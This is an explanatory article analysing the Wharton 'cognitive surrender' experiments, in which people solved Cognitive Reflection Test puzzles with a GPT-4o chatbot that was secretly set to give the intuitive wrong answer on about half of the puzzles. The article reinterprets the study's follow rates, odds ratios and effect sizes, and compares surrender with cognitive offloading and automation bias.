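# The Wharton "cognitive surrender" study: accepting wrong AI answers, trust and confidence

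## The study and how it was run

The Wharton "cognitive surrender" study is a set of three experiments on what people do with a chatbot's answers when those answers may be wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often. Having the chatbot available also raised people's confidence, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny.

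Gideon Nave is an associate professor of marketing at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Steven Shaw was a postdoctoral researcher there at the time and has since moved to King's College London. Shaw and Nave posted *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* on 11 January 2026 on SSRN, a repository for working papers, and it is also on PsyArXiv, a similar repository for psychology. It still seems to be a preprint. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, covered it for the news site PsyPost at the end of April as a Wharton research paper and named no journal. Shaw's staff page, the Wharton School's *Steven Shaw*, still listed no journal for it in mid-November 2026, though it did for several of his other papers. The abstract on that page has the same sample size and figures as the January version, so there is no sign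 of a substantial revision.

Shaw and Nave preregistered all three experiments, meaning that they put their hypotheses and planned analyses on file in advance.

### Intuition, deliberation and the puzzles

The paper's title plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized dual-process theory. In this theory, System 1 thinking is intuition, which is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, while System 2 thinking is deliberation, which is slow and takes effort. Nave illustrated the difference with two arithmetic problems on a call with The Capitol Forum, a news and analysis service (*Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"*, 2026). The answer to two plus two comes to mind without effort. Multiplying 1,347 by 12 takes effort, and Nave thought a person might do it for $100 but might not bother otherwise.

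The point at which people move from the first kind of thinking to the second is important to the experiments. According to Nave, intuition supplies an answer first, and people deliberate only if prompted by a large enough reward, a conflict between two considerations, or a lack of confidence in that answer. A person who is able to solve an easy problem can therefore still get it wrong because nothing prompted them to deliberate.

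Psychologists have criticised the two-system picture for years, and Shaw and Nave call it simplistic too. They still use it as a frame, and add System 3, their name for reasoning that an AI does outside the brain. Nave argues that this should count as a separate system because a chatbot can look as analytical as deliberation while taking the user about as little effort as intuition.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of short puzzles that each suggest an appealing wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Kahneman and his colleague Shane Frederick attribute this to the way $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and to 10 cents being about the right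 size for the answer.

But 10 cents is wrong. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, which adds up to $1.10. Every CRT puzzle has a lure, which in this one is the 10-cent answer.

*The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* recounts that Kahneman and Frederick introduced the bat and ball problem in a 2002 chapter, and that Frederick added two more puzzles in 2005 to make the original test. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people must work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people must work out when it covered half the lake. The tempting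 answer is day 24, but the correct answer is day 47, because the patch doubled in size the next day.

These puzzles suited Shaw and Nave because people working alone mostly give one of two numbers, the correct answer or the lure. The usual reading is that people who type the lure probably went with intuition, while those who type the correct answer probably stopped to check. Although checking takes only simple arithmetic, Shaw said on the call that people who do seven such puzzles unaided tend to get about half of them right. That leaves plenty of room for a chatbot to raise or lower the score.

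Many participants in online research have already seen the CRT's bat-and-ball problem, which appears in best-selling books and is cited in thousands of papers. Anyone who remembers the answer doesn't need to reflect. Shaw and Nave adapted their seven items from earlier work by Manfredi and Nave, who had reworded the puzzles to get around this problem. For all seven, participants typed in a number instead of choosing from a list, so neither the lure nor the correct answer was on the screen unless the chatbot showed it.

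### One trial from start to finish

In each trial, the participant saw one puzzle on the screen. In the conditions with AI, the screen also showed a chat window running GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. Using it was optional. In *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, an interview with the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw recalled the instruction as "You can use AI if you want to, but you don't have to."

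Suppose the puzzle was the bat and ball, though the real items were worded differently. The participant could answer without using the chat, or could send the chatbot as many messages as they liked, about anything. GPT-4o behaved normally on other subjects; Shaw's examples were Winston Churchill and Pokémon cards. But if the participant asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made the chatbot give a predetermined answer with a short rationale. On an AI-Accurate trial it gave the correct answer, 5 cents, and on an AI-Faulty trial it confidently gave the lure, 10 cents. The participant then typed a final answer, which could be the chatbot's number or any other.

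For each puzzle, random assignment determined whether the chatbot would give a correct or incorrect answer. Each person with the chatbot therefore saw a mix of the two, about half each on average, with no warning of which was coming. Shaw and Nave told participants about the set-up only in the debriefing. Because the hidden instructions fixed the answer, GPT-4o's own skill at such puzzles could affect only how convincing its rationale was, not whether its answer was right.

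The labels "AI-Accurate" and "AI-Faulty" apply to a trial whether or not the participant opened the chat. A person who solved an AI-Faulty puzzle without opening the chat never saw a wrong answer, but that puzzle still counts in the accuracy figure for AI-Faulty trials. Wharton Executive Education's summary for managers, *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), wrongly describes the main accuracy figures as the scores of participants who consulted the chatbot. They are averages over all the trials on which the chatbot was available, including the many on which people left it closed.

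### The three experiments

All participants did seven puzzles. The experiments differed in who had the chatbot and in the conditions under which people worked.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 359 | 485 | 450 |
| Setting | Laboratory | Laboratory (138) and online (347) | Online |
| Groups | No chatbot (121); chatbot (238) | 30 seconds per puzzle (228); no limit (257) | Payment and feedback; neither (about half each) |
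| Puzzles without the chatbot | All seven for the first group, none for the second | One per person | One per person |
| Confidence rating | Once, after the puzzles | Once, after the puzzles | After each puzzle |

Study 1 is the most direct test of the effect of chatbot access because participants were randomly assigned to have it or not. Shaw and Nave call the condition without a chatbot Brain-Only. They put about twice as many people in the chatbot group, which makes sense because that group's trials were split again into AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty. Multiplying the published group sizes by seven trials per person gives 847 Brain-Only trials and 1,666 chatbot trials, or about 830 each for AI-Accurate and AI-Faulty. The actual counts may be slightly lower if some answers were missing.

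Study 2 added time pressure. Earlier research had found that people under a deadline deliberate less and rely more on intuition, and Shaw and Nave expected them to rely more on the chatbot too. Roughly half the participants had a 30-second countdown on each puzzle. Shaw and Nave followed a common convention and counted a puzzle as wrong if the time ran out, so some of the timed group's errors are blanks, which are not evidence that anyone fell for a lure. Typing a question to the chatbot and reading the reply also takes time, so the deadline limited chatbot use as well as thinking.

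Study 3, by contrast, was designed to give one group a reason to check the chatbot and the information to notice its mistakes. Shaw and Nave recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group earned $0.20 for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other group had no bonus or feedback. Because payment and feedback always came together, the experiment can show their combined effect but not the effect of each. Shaw and Nave report 238 people with payment and feedback and 212 without, but their later count of Brain-Only trials, one per person, lists 212 for the group with payment and feedback. The two numbers were probably swapped somewhere, and the discrepancy matters little.

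Studies 2 and 3 measured the baseline differently. Every participant did six puzzles with the chatbot available and one, at a random point in the sequence, without it. A single puzzle shows little about one person, but the average across a few hundred people gives a usable estimate of how well the group does unaided. This baseline is arguably less pure than the one in Study 1, because participants had the chatbot for the rest of the session. Some will have just used it, so they may have approached the solo puzzle differently from people who never had any help.

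Another 81 people did the Study 1 procedure online, to check that the result was not peculiar to the laboratory. Shaw and Nave left them out of the Study 1 results but included them in an analysis that pooled the trials from all three experiments. That analysis covers 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. The separate samples add up to 1,375 people, and 1,372 people with seven puzzles each would make 9,604 trials, so the pool is missing three people and 11 of the remaining people's answers, too few to affect the results.

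Laboratory participants worked in private cubicles on identical equipment. Online participants had to use a desktop or laptop and were told not to use outside aids, although this rule seems hard to enforce fully.

### What Shaw and Nave measured

Accuracy is the share of puzzles with the correct final answer. Chat use is the share of available trials on which the participant consulted the chatbot. On these chat-engaged trials, Shaw and Nave counted the participant as following the chatbot if the final answer matched the chatbot's, and as overriding it if the two differed. The follow rate is the share of chat-engaged trials on which the participant followed the chatbot, and the 80% figure is a follow rate for AI-Faulty trials. An override can still be wrong, as when a participant rejects the chatbot's answer of 10 cents and types 15.

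For Studies 2 and 3, Shaw and Nave also divided participants by how often they used the chatbot. "AI-Users" used it on two or more puzzles, and "Independents" used it once or never. Participants' own choices determined their group, so a difference between the groups may reflect the kind of person who opens a chatbot as much as the chatbot's effect.

Participants rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100. In Studies 1 and 2 they gave one rating for all their answers after the last puzzle. In Study 3 they rated each answer separately, before any feedback. A single overall rating cannot show whether a person felt surer of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so only Study 3 has data on confidence in particular answers. Shaw and Nave also mention response times among the outcomes they analysed, but the main text has no response-time results. The time people spent on a reply would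 have given some indication of how closely they looked at it.

After the puzzles, participants answered the questionnaires in random order. Trust in AI is the score on three items about AI in general, from a scale of trust in automated systems that other researchers published in 2000. Five items measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Study 1 also had a 15-item measure of the need for closure, roughly a dislike of leaving questions open. Everyone finished with a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

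The order matters most for trust. People in the chatbot conditions rated their trust in AI after a session in which the chatbot was set to be wrong about half the time, and those given feedback in Study 3 had also been learning which of their answers were wrong. Their scores therefore don't cleanly measure how much they trusted AI before the session.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

Shaw and Nave report most differences in two ways. Take an invented example in which 60% of one group and 75% of another solve a puzzle. The difference is 15 percentage points, which is just one percentage minus the other. (It is also a 25% increase, since 15 is a quarter of 60, which is why "points" and "per cent" are worth keeping apart.)

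The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the first group the odds of solving the puzzle are 60 to 40, or 1.5. In the second they are 75 to 25, or 3. The odds ratio is 3 divided by 1.5, which is 2. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and one below 1 would mean that the second group was less likely than the first to solve the puzzle. Although the odds doubled, people in the second group are only 1.25 times as likely to solve the puzzle (75% compared with 60%). Near 0% or 100%, a small change in percentage points can produce a large odds ratio. Going from 90% to 95%, for example, raises the odds from 9 to 19, an odds ratio of about 2.1.

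The odds ratios in the paper come from statistical models that account for differences in people's skill and in the puzzles' difficulty. Each ratio compares the odds for a given person on a given puzzle, and it is usually further from 1 than the ratio calculated from the raw percentages. The two often differ even when both are correct.

People score higher or lower on traits such as trust in AI, so there are no two conditions to compare. Shaw and Nave converted these scores so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. An odds ratio of 2 for trust would mean that the odds of the outcome double with each standard deviation increase in the trust score.

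## What it means that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time

### Where the figure comes from

The 80% figure comes from Study 1. Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on 52.8% of AI-Faulty trials. When they did, their final answer matched its wrong answer 79.8% of the time. On AI-Accurate trials, they opened it about as often (54.4%) and, when they did, followed its correct answer 92.7% of the time.

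As a share of all AI-Faulty trials the figure is much lower, because 79.8% of 52.8% is about 42%. Shaw and Nave don't give that number, but it follows directly from the two that they do give. The same multiplication gives every outcome per 100 trials:

| What the participant did | Per 100 AI-Faulty trials | Per 100 AI-Accurate trials |
|---|---|---|
| Left the chat closed | 47 | 46 |
| Opened it and followed its answer | 42 | 50 |
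| Opened it and gave a different answer | 11 | 4 |

The 80% figure is an average follow rate, not the share of people who accepted wrong answers. Each person with access to the chatbot had three or four AI-Faulty puzzles on average and asked the chatbot about roughly half of them. The same 80% could arise if nearly everyone accepted the wrong answers most of the time, or if most people always accepted them and a minority never did.

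Shaw and Nave give a 95% confidence interval of 75.9% to 83.4%, which is roughly the range of true rates that would fit the data. The group sizes imply about 440 AI-Faulty trials with the chat open, and 440 unrelated answers would produce an interval that wide. But many people gave more than one answer, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. In the later experiments, people followed wrong answers between 58% and 80% of the time, depending on the conditions.

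The paper reports that people followed wrong answers on "roughly four out of five chat-engaged trials", meaning puzzles on which they opened the chat. The technology news site The Next Web left out that condition in *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* (20 June 2026), which says that "participants accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time". This is defensible if read strictly, since nobody can accept an answer they never asked for. But the article doesn't mention that people left the chat closed on nearly half of the puzzles, so most readers will probably conclude that people answered wrongly four times out of five when the AI was wrong. The site repeated the figure without the condition on 19 July in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

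The June article also gives the rise in confidence as "11.7%", but Shaw and Nave found a rise of 11.7 percentage points, from 65.3 to 77.0, which is an increase of about 18%.

### Accuracy with and without the chatbot

The follow rate shows what people did with the chatbot's answers. To see whether they ended up better or worse off, we need accuracy. People in the Brain-Only condition solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% on AI-Accurate trials and 31.5% on AI-Faulty trials. Having the chatbot therefore raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was set to be right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was set to be wrong. (The paper's abstract gives the Study 1 drop as 15 points, but the percentages in the results section come to 14.3. The drop in Study 3 was 15.0.)

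The chatbot was wrong on about half of the trials, so people's average accuracy with it was about 51%, five points higher than with no chatbot (the Brain-Only group). Shaw and Nave don't report this average for Study 1. Some of this small gap may be chance, because a few unusually strong or weak solvers in either group could shift it by a point or two.

Studies 2 and 3 mostly point the same way. Here the comparison is with the one puzzle that each person did without the chatbot:

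| Group | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The exception is the group with payment and feedback, possibly because those people solved 64% of the puzzles unaided, while the chatbot was right only half the time. People in the other groups solved less than half unaided, so the chatbot was at least as accurate as they were. They also followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, at least in Study 1, which raised the average a little further.

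People on AI-Faulty trials were still 14 points less likely to solve the problem than people without the chatbot. The average also depends on Shaw and Nave's choice to make half of the chatbot's answers wrong. A higher share of wrong answers would have lowered the average.

### Many people give the lure without any help

Suppose a participant asks the chatbot about the bat and the ball, reads "10 cents" and types 10 cents. Shaw and Nave count that as following the chatbot. But 10 cents is the wrong answer most people come up with on their own, so this participant may have thought of it before opening the chat and asked only to check. In that case the chatbot failed to correct the mistake, and perhaps made the person more confident in it, but did not cause it.

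The follow rate mixes people whom the chatbot misled with people who were already wrong, because the chatbot gave the lure, the intuitive wrong answer. If it had given an arbitrary wrong answer such as 37 cents, nearly every match would have been due to the chatbot, since almost nobody arrives at 37 cents alone. But the lure is more believable, and people may have followed it more readily for that reason.

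How large the second group is depends on how often people give the lure unaided. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave the three original puzzles to 2,272 German-speaking volunteers of all ages, with no time limit:

| Puzzle | Correct | Lure | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 28.3% | 68.1% | 2.3% |
| Machines and widgets | 55.0% | 33.1% | 10.0% |
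| Lily pads | 53.0% | 34.9% | 8.0% |

The rest left the puzzle blank. On average people got 45% right, almost exactly the Brain-Only rate in Study 1. Nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers they wrote down were the lure. Newcomers are probably more likely to give that answer, since people who had never seen such puzzles averaged 1.21 correct answers out of three, compared with 1.65 for those who had.

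*Upon Repeated Reflection* found much the same for the bat and ball in an online experiment with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Of the participants, 43.5% gave the correct answer, 53.2% gave the lure, and only 3.3% gave anything else.

People in the Brain-Only condition got 54.2% of their answers wrong. If nearly nine in ten of those errors were lures, about 47% of their answers would have matched those of a faulty chatbot they never saw. A baseline like that is a better comparison for the 79.8% than zero. This estimate is rough because Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles, which may have weakened or strengthened the lures, and because the main text of their paper doesn't give the number of lures among Brain-Only answers.

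Lures are also hard to correct. *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* summarises a 2023 paper by Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick that reported 59 studies of the bat and ball problem. Even when the researchers told online participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half of them kept that answer. So people who keep it after a chatbot has agreed with them may not be deferring to the chatbot.

### How many correct answers the wrong advice cost

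Comparing accuracy between the conditions avoids most of this problem. Someone who would have typed 10 cents with or without the chatbot is wrong either way, so they add nothing to the difference. Because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the conditions at random, the 14.3-point drop is a fair estimate of how much access to a chatbot lowered people's accuracy when it was wrong about the puzzle.

That 14.3-point drop is an average over all AI-Faulty trials, including the 47% on which people didn't open the chat. If having a chatbot available makes no difference to people who don't open it, the whole drop comes from the other 52.8% of trials, where it averages about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528).

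In every 100 AI-Faulty trials on which people opened the chat, they followed the wrong answer on 80. Accuracy on these trials was about 27 points lower than it would have been without the chatbot, so roughly 27 of the 80 wrong answers replaced a correct one. The other 53 or so would have been wrong anyway. This split is an estimate from the published percentages; Shaw and Nave don't report it.

The same calculation works for correct AI answers. Dividing the 25.2-point gain by 0.544 gives 46 points, so of every 93 correct answers people followed, about 46 replaced a wrong one, and people would have answered the rest correctly without the AI.

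The estimate of 27 has a wide margin of error. Even if every trial were independent, the published standard errors would give a range of about 18 to 36, and the true range is wider because each person answered several puzzles. The estimate is also a net figure. A few people may have spotted a flaw in the chatbot's rationale and then solved a puzzle they would otherwise have missed. Each of them would cancel out someone who lost a correct answer, so the number of correct answers lost may be somewhat higher than 27.

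#### Checking the assumption

The estimate assumes that having access to the AI doesn't affect how people answer on trials where they don't open the chat. One way to check this is to calculate their accuracy on those trials, which Shaw and Nave don't report for Study 1.

AI-Accurate trials are easier to analyze because participants who opened the chat were right exactly when they followed the chatbot. They opened it in 54.4 of every 100 trials and followed it in 92.7% of those, which gives 50.4 correct answers. There were 71.0 correct answers in total, so the other 20.6 came from the 45.6 trials with the chat closed, an accuracy of 45%.

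On AI-Faulty trials, everyone who followed the chatbot was wrong, but those who overrode it weren't always right. In the pooled data from all three experiments, people followed wrong answers 73.2% of the time, and about three-quarters of the overrides were correct. If the same share was correct in Study 1, accuracy with the chat closed was about 50%. If every override was correct, it was 44%. Combining the two kinds of trial gives an accuracy between 45% and 48%, close to the Brain-Only figure of 45.8%.

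This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. People might have left the chat closed mainly on puzzles they found easy, which would raise their accuracy, while also trying less hard because help was available, which would lower it. The two effects could cancel out. Results from participants who rarely used the chatbot give the assumption some further support. In Study 2, those who opened it once or never did not differ reliably in accuracy from the Brain-Only baseline, with or without the time limit. In Study 3, such participants solved 44.7% of the puzzles without payment and feedback, compared with a baseline of 42.4%, and 64.6% with them, compared with 64.2%.

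A small error in the assumption wouldn't change the estimate much. If having the chatbot available lowered accuracy by two points on closed-chat trials, the estimate would fall from 27 to about 25.

#### How to read the 27 and the 53

The wrong advice did the most harm to people who would have solved the puzzle alone. With the faulty chatbot, people got only 15 to 20 of the 100 open-chat trials right, compared with an estimated 42 to 47 without it. They therefore lost around six in ten of the correct answers they would otherwise have given.

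The 53 also don't show that people examined the chatbot's answer. A person who copies "10 cents" without reading the puzzle has accepted it uncritically, whether or not they would have solved the puzzle alone. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before people opened the chat, so nobody can tell whether a participant began a given trial with the intuitive wrong answer in mind, the correct answer or no answer. If they had asked, they could have counted how many people switched from right to wrong.

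Wrong AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know, which accuracy scores don't measure. Shaw and Nave's puzzles require a number, so a wild guess counts the same as a firmly held error. In real life, a person who is unsure can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave people that option in five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. The Next Web reported that people admitted not knowing in 44% of responses without AI and 3% with it, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

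Some of those extra wrong answers replaced correct ones, but many replaced "I don't know". This matters for the 53, because a person who would have been wrong anyway on a puzzle that requires a number might have said they weren't sure if given the choice. Taking wrong advice instead of saying "I don't know" is a real loss, and Study 1 could not detect it.

### What "14 times lower odds" means

Shaw and Nave write that participants had "~14 times lower odds" of solving AI-Faulty puzzles than AI-Accurate ones. This sounds far larger than the gap in the share of puzzles solved, which was 31.5% for AI-Faulty and 71.0% for AI-Accurate, a factor of about 2.3.

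Part of the explanation is that odds differ from percentages. The odds of solving an AI-Accurate puzzle were 71 to 29, or about 2.4, and the odds of solving an AI-Faulty one were 31.5 to 68.5, or about 0.46. The first is about 5.3 times the second. The model's adjustment for differences between people and between puzzles accounts for the remaining gap between 5 and 14.

Suppose Ana solves 90% of puzzles when the chatbot is right and 50% when it is wrong. Her odds of solving a puzzle fall ninefold, from 9:1 to 1:1. Ben, a weaker solver, gets 50% and 10%, so his odds also fall ninefold, from 1:1 to 1:9. Their average success rates are 70% and 30%, and the odds calculated from those averages fall by a factor of only 5.4. Both figures are correct, but the larger one describes the change for each person and the smaller one the change for the pair as a group.

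The same thing happens with 359 people and seven puzzles:

| Comparison | Accuracy | Odds ratio from the raw percentages | Odds ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Accurate against Brain-Only | 71.0% and 45.8% | 2.9 | 5.20 |
| AI-Faulty against Brain-Only | 31.5% and 45.8% | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| AI-Faulty against AI-Accurate | 31.5% and 71.0% | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The "14 times" comes from dividing 1 by 0.07, and its confidence interval runs from about 9 to 20. The claim is correct as long as it says "odds". Shaw and Nave drop that word when they describe the pooled analysis, writing that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the chatbot was right. The 16 is also an odds ratio and can't be a ratio of percentages, since 16 times 31.5% is more than 500%.

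### What the effect size compares

The paper's headline effect size is a Cohen's h of 0.81. Cohen's h measures the distance between two percentages after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than from 50% to 55%. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An h of 0.81 is about the distance from 50% to 86%. The figure was similar in all three experiments, between 0.78 and 0.86, when Shaw and Nave pooled their data.

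The effect size of 0.81 compares AI-Accurate with AI-Faulty trials, so it combines the benefit of right answers with the harm of wrong ones. The same formula gives about 0.52 for the rise from Brain-Only to AI-Accurate and about 0.29 for the fall from Brain-Only to AI-Faulty. Most of the large effect therefore comes from people doing better when the AI was right, and the harm alone is between a small and a medium effect.

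Shaw and Nave call this contrast the "behavioral signature of cognitive surrender". Surrender would produce a large contrast, because the accuracy of people who copy the chatbot rises and falls with the chatbot's. But people can also benefit from a correct answer without surrendering to it. A participant who was about to type 10 cents, but read the chatbot's explanation for 5 cents, checked the sum and changed their mind, would add as much to the 0.81 as one who copied the answer without checking it.

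## Cognitive surrender, cognitive offloading and automation bias

Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender in two slightly different ways. In the abstract, it is the act of adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny on a particular occasion. Later in the paper, it is a "tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to the AI, especially when its answers are fluent, confident and easy to get.

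Both definitions are about how a person thinks before answering, and neither requires the answer to be wrong. Someone who copies an answer without examining it has surrendered just as much if the answer is correct. Shaw and Nave add that surrendering can be sensible when the AI is more reliable than the person.

### Offloading, automation bias and the extended mind

Shaw and Nave argue that three older ideas resemble cognitive surrender but don't fully cover it. The closest is cognitive offloading, which the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed in 2016. People offload when they use something outside their heads to reduce the mental work of a task, such as a calculator to split a restaurant bill. The diner still decides what to add and what to divide by, and would probably notice if each share came to $900. Shaw and Nave count this as offloading because the person deliberately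 hands over one part of the task and keeps control of the rest.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in the 1990s. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes it as giving automated recommendations too much weight, checking them less and so inheriting their errors. It can lead to errors of commission, such as accepting a spell-checker's wrong correction, and errors of omission, such as overlooking "form" typed for "from" because the spell-checker didn't flag it.

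In their 1998 argument for the "extended mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers claimed that an object outside the body can be part of a person's mind if the person uses it in the right way. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up as other people would search their memories. Clark and Chalmers treated Otto's automatic trust in the notebook as a reason to count it as part of his mind, whereas Shaw and Nave would see automatic trust in a chatbot as a sign of surrender. One difference is that Otto had already accepted each entry when he wrote it down, while participants in the experiments were seeing the chatbot's answers for the first time.

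In practice these ideas overlap. Shaw and Nave use GPS navigation as an example of offloading, but on the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave compared surrender to following GPS directions into a lake. The difference is whether the driver is still watching the road. Driving into the lake is also a clear example of an error of commission, which is a form of automation bias. Shaw and Nave say automation bias refers to particular errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which the person stops deliberating altogether.

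Risko himself uses "offloading" more broadly than they do. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, describes a student with a maths problem who might let an AI submit the answer, review the AI's solution first, or ask only for a hint about the approach. The article treats all three as offloading, with the first offloading the work entirely. On this view, surrender is the most extreme form of offloading, with no sharp boundary between the two.

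The degree of offloading still matters. Cash and colleagues describe an experiment in which high-school students practised maths with an AI that would solve the problems for them. On a later test without AI, they did worse than students who had never had it. Students who practised with an AI tutor designed to probe their knowledge instead of giving answers did no worse.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard draws a sharper distinction. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students on an online maths platform, reports his view that a person who offloads keeps the executive part of the reasoning, and that generative AI makes it possible to hand over that part too. Earlier, in *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard argued that people can gain knowledge through processes that extend into their tools, but that intellectual virtue can extend this way only within limits. His work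 supports the distinction between offloading and surrender, but it can't show which occurred in a given experiment.

### The routes from puzzle to answer

Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory treats intuition (System 1), deliberation (System 2) and AI (System 3) as three systems that interact, any of which can produce a person's final answer. They list six routes from a question to a response. The table applies them to the bat and ball:

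| Route | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Thinks of 10 cents and types it |
| Deliberation | Thinks of 10 cents, has doubts, and works out 5 cents |
| Cognitive offloading | Works on the puzzle, gets the AI to help with part of it, and uses the result |
| Cognitive surrender | Glances at the puzzle, asks the AI and types its answer without checking |
| Autopilot | Passes the puzzle to the AI without thinking about it at all and types the reply |
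| Hybrid routes | Checks the AI's answer before adopting it, or overrides it, or invents reasons for an answer afterwards |

Autopilot is the most extreme route, and Shaw and Nave write that in it the question never reaches the person's side of the "brain boundary". That is hard to take literally in these experiments, since participants had to open the chat, enter the puzzle and type a number. The closest they could come to autopilot was to paste the puzzle in unread and copy the answer. Shaw and Nave didn't try to separate autopilot from surrender in their results, and both would lead to the same final answer.

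### How Shaw and Nave counted surrender

To turn the definition into a number, Shaw and Nave took the trials from all three experiments on which the participant opened the chat and the chatbot was wrong. They don't say how many there were, but the published trial counts and rates of chat use suggest about 2,000. They then sorted these trials by the final answer:

| Final answer | Example | Shaw and Nave's label | Share |
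|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's wrong answer | 10 cents | Cognitive surrender | 73.2% |
| The correct answer | 5 cents | Cognitive offloading | 19.7% |
| A different wrong answer | 15 cents | Failed override | 7.1% |

The 73.2% is the follow rate for wrong answers, pooled across the experiments. It leaves out anyone who copied a correct answer without thinking, although they would also meet the definition of cognitive surrender. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a study of people with diabetes who use computing systems over a long period, similarly separates disengagement (no longer interpreting and questioning a system's output) from accepting wrong recommendations, because people can disengage from a system that works well.

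The split changed with the conditions. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9% and offloading rose to 37.1%. With the 30-second limit, offloading fell to 6.2% and failed overrides rose to 13.8%, which leaves 80% for surrender. That doesn't match the 72.3% follow rate that Shaw and Nave report for wrong answers in the same group. They may have handled timed-out puzzles differently in the two analyses. If they counted some unanswered puzzles as failed overrides, the participants who ran out of time on them may not have resisted the chatbot at all.

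The labels also don't fit Shaw and Nave's own list of routes, where checking an AI's answer before adopting it and overriding the AI are both hybrid routes. In their count, adopting a wrong answer is surrender even if the person checked it first, and overriding it with the correct answer is offloading.

### Three people who type 10 cents

Suppose Carla, Daniel and Ella each ask the faulty chatbot about the bat and ball, and all three type 10 cents.

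Carla reads the chatbot's explanation, which subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and gets 10 cents. She repeats the subtraction, finds that it is correct and accepts the answer. She does check the answer, but poorly, because she overlooks that the bat must cost $1.00 *more* than the ball.

Daniel thought of 10 cents as soon as he read the puzzle, then opened the chat to check. He accepted the reply too easily, but it didn't change his answer.

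Ella pastes the puzzle into the chat without reading it and types the number that comes back.

Shaw and Nave count all three as surrender, but only Ella clearly fits the definition. Carla examined the answer before she adopted it. Daniel is harder to classify. He didn't examine the reply, but he already had his own answer, and Shaw and Nave describe surrender as adopting an answer instead of constructing one. We can't tell from the final answers how many participants were like each of them, so the 73.2% is best read as an upper limit on surrender in these trials. Dolan wrote in the PsyPost article that the findings suggest people tend to adopt AI answers "without critical thought", but the experiments only recorded which answers they adopted.

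Study 3 gives some indirect evidence that low effort was involved. Participants who received payment and feedback rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who received neither. This suggests that many in the second group could have caught the error if they had tried harder or known that errors were likely. But payment and feedback raised accuracy by about as much (22 points) when participants worked without the chatbot, so they seem to have been holding back effort whether or not they had an AI to rely on.

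### Whether overriding the chatbot is offloading

A fourth participant, Farid, reads the chatbot's answer of "10 cents", rejects it and works out that the ball costs 5 cents. Shaw and Nave count this as cognitive offloading, but it is hard to see what he offloaded. The chatbot did none of the work that led to his answer, and he also had to read its explanation and find the mistake. At most, he tried to hand over the puzzle and then solved it himself. He may not even have tried to hand it over, since he could have solved it before opening the chat to confirm his answer.

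A clearer case of offloading would be someone who gets a correct answer from the AI, checks it and uses it. That could happen only on AI-Accurate trials, which the count excludes. The experiments also gave people little chance to hand over just part of a puzzle, because the AI gave a complete answer when they asked about it.

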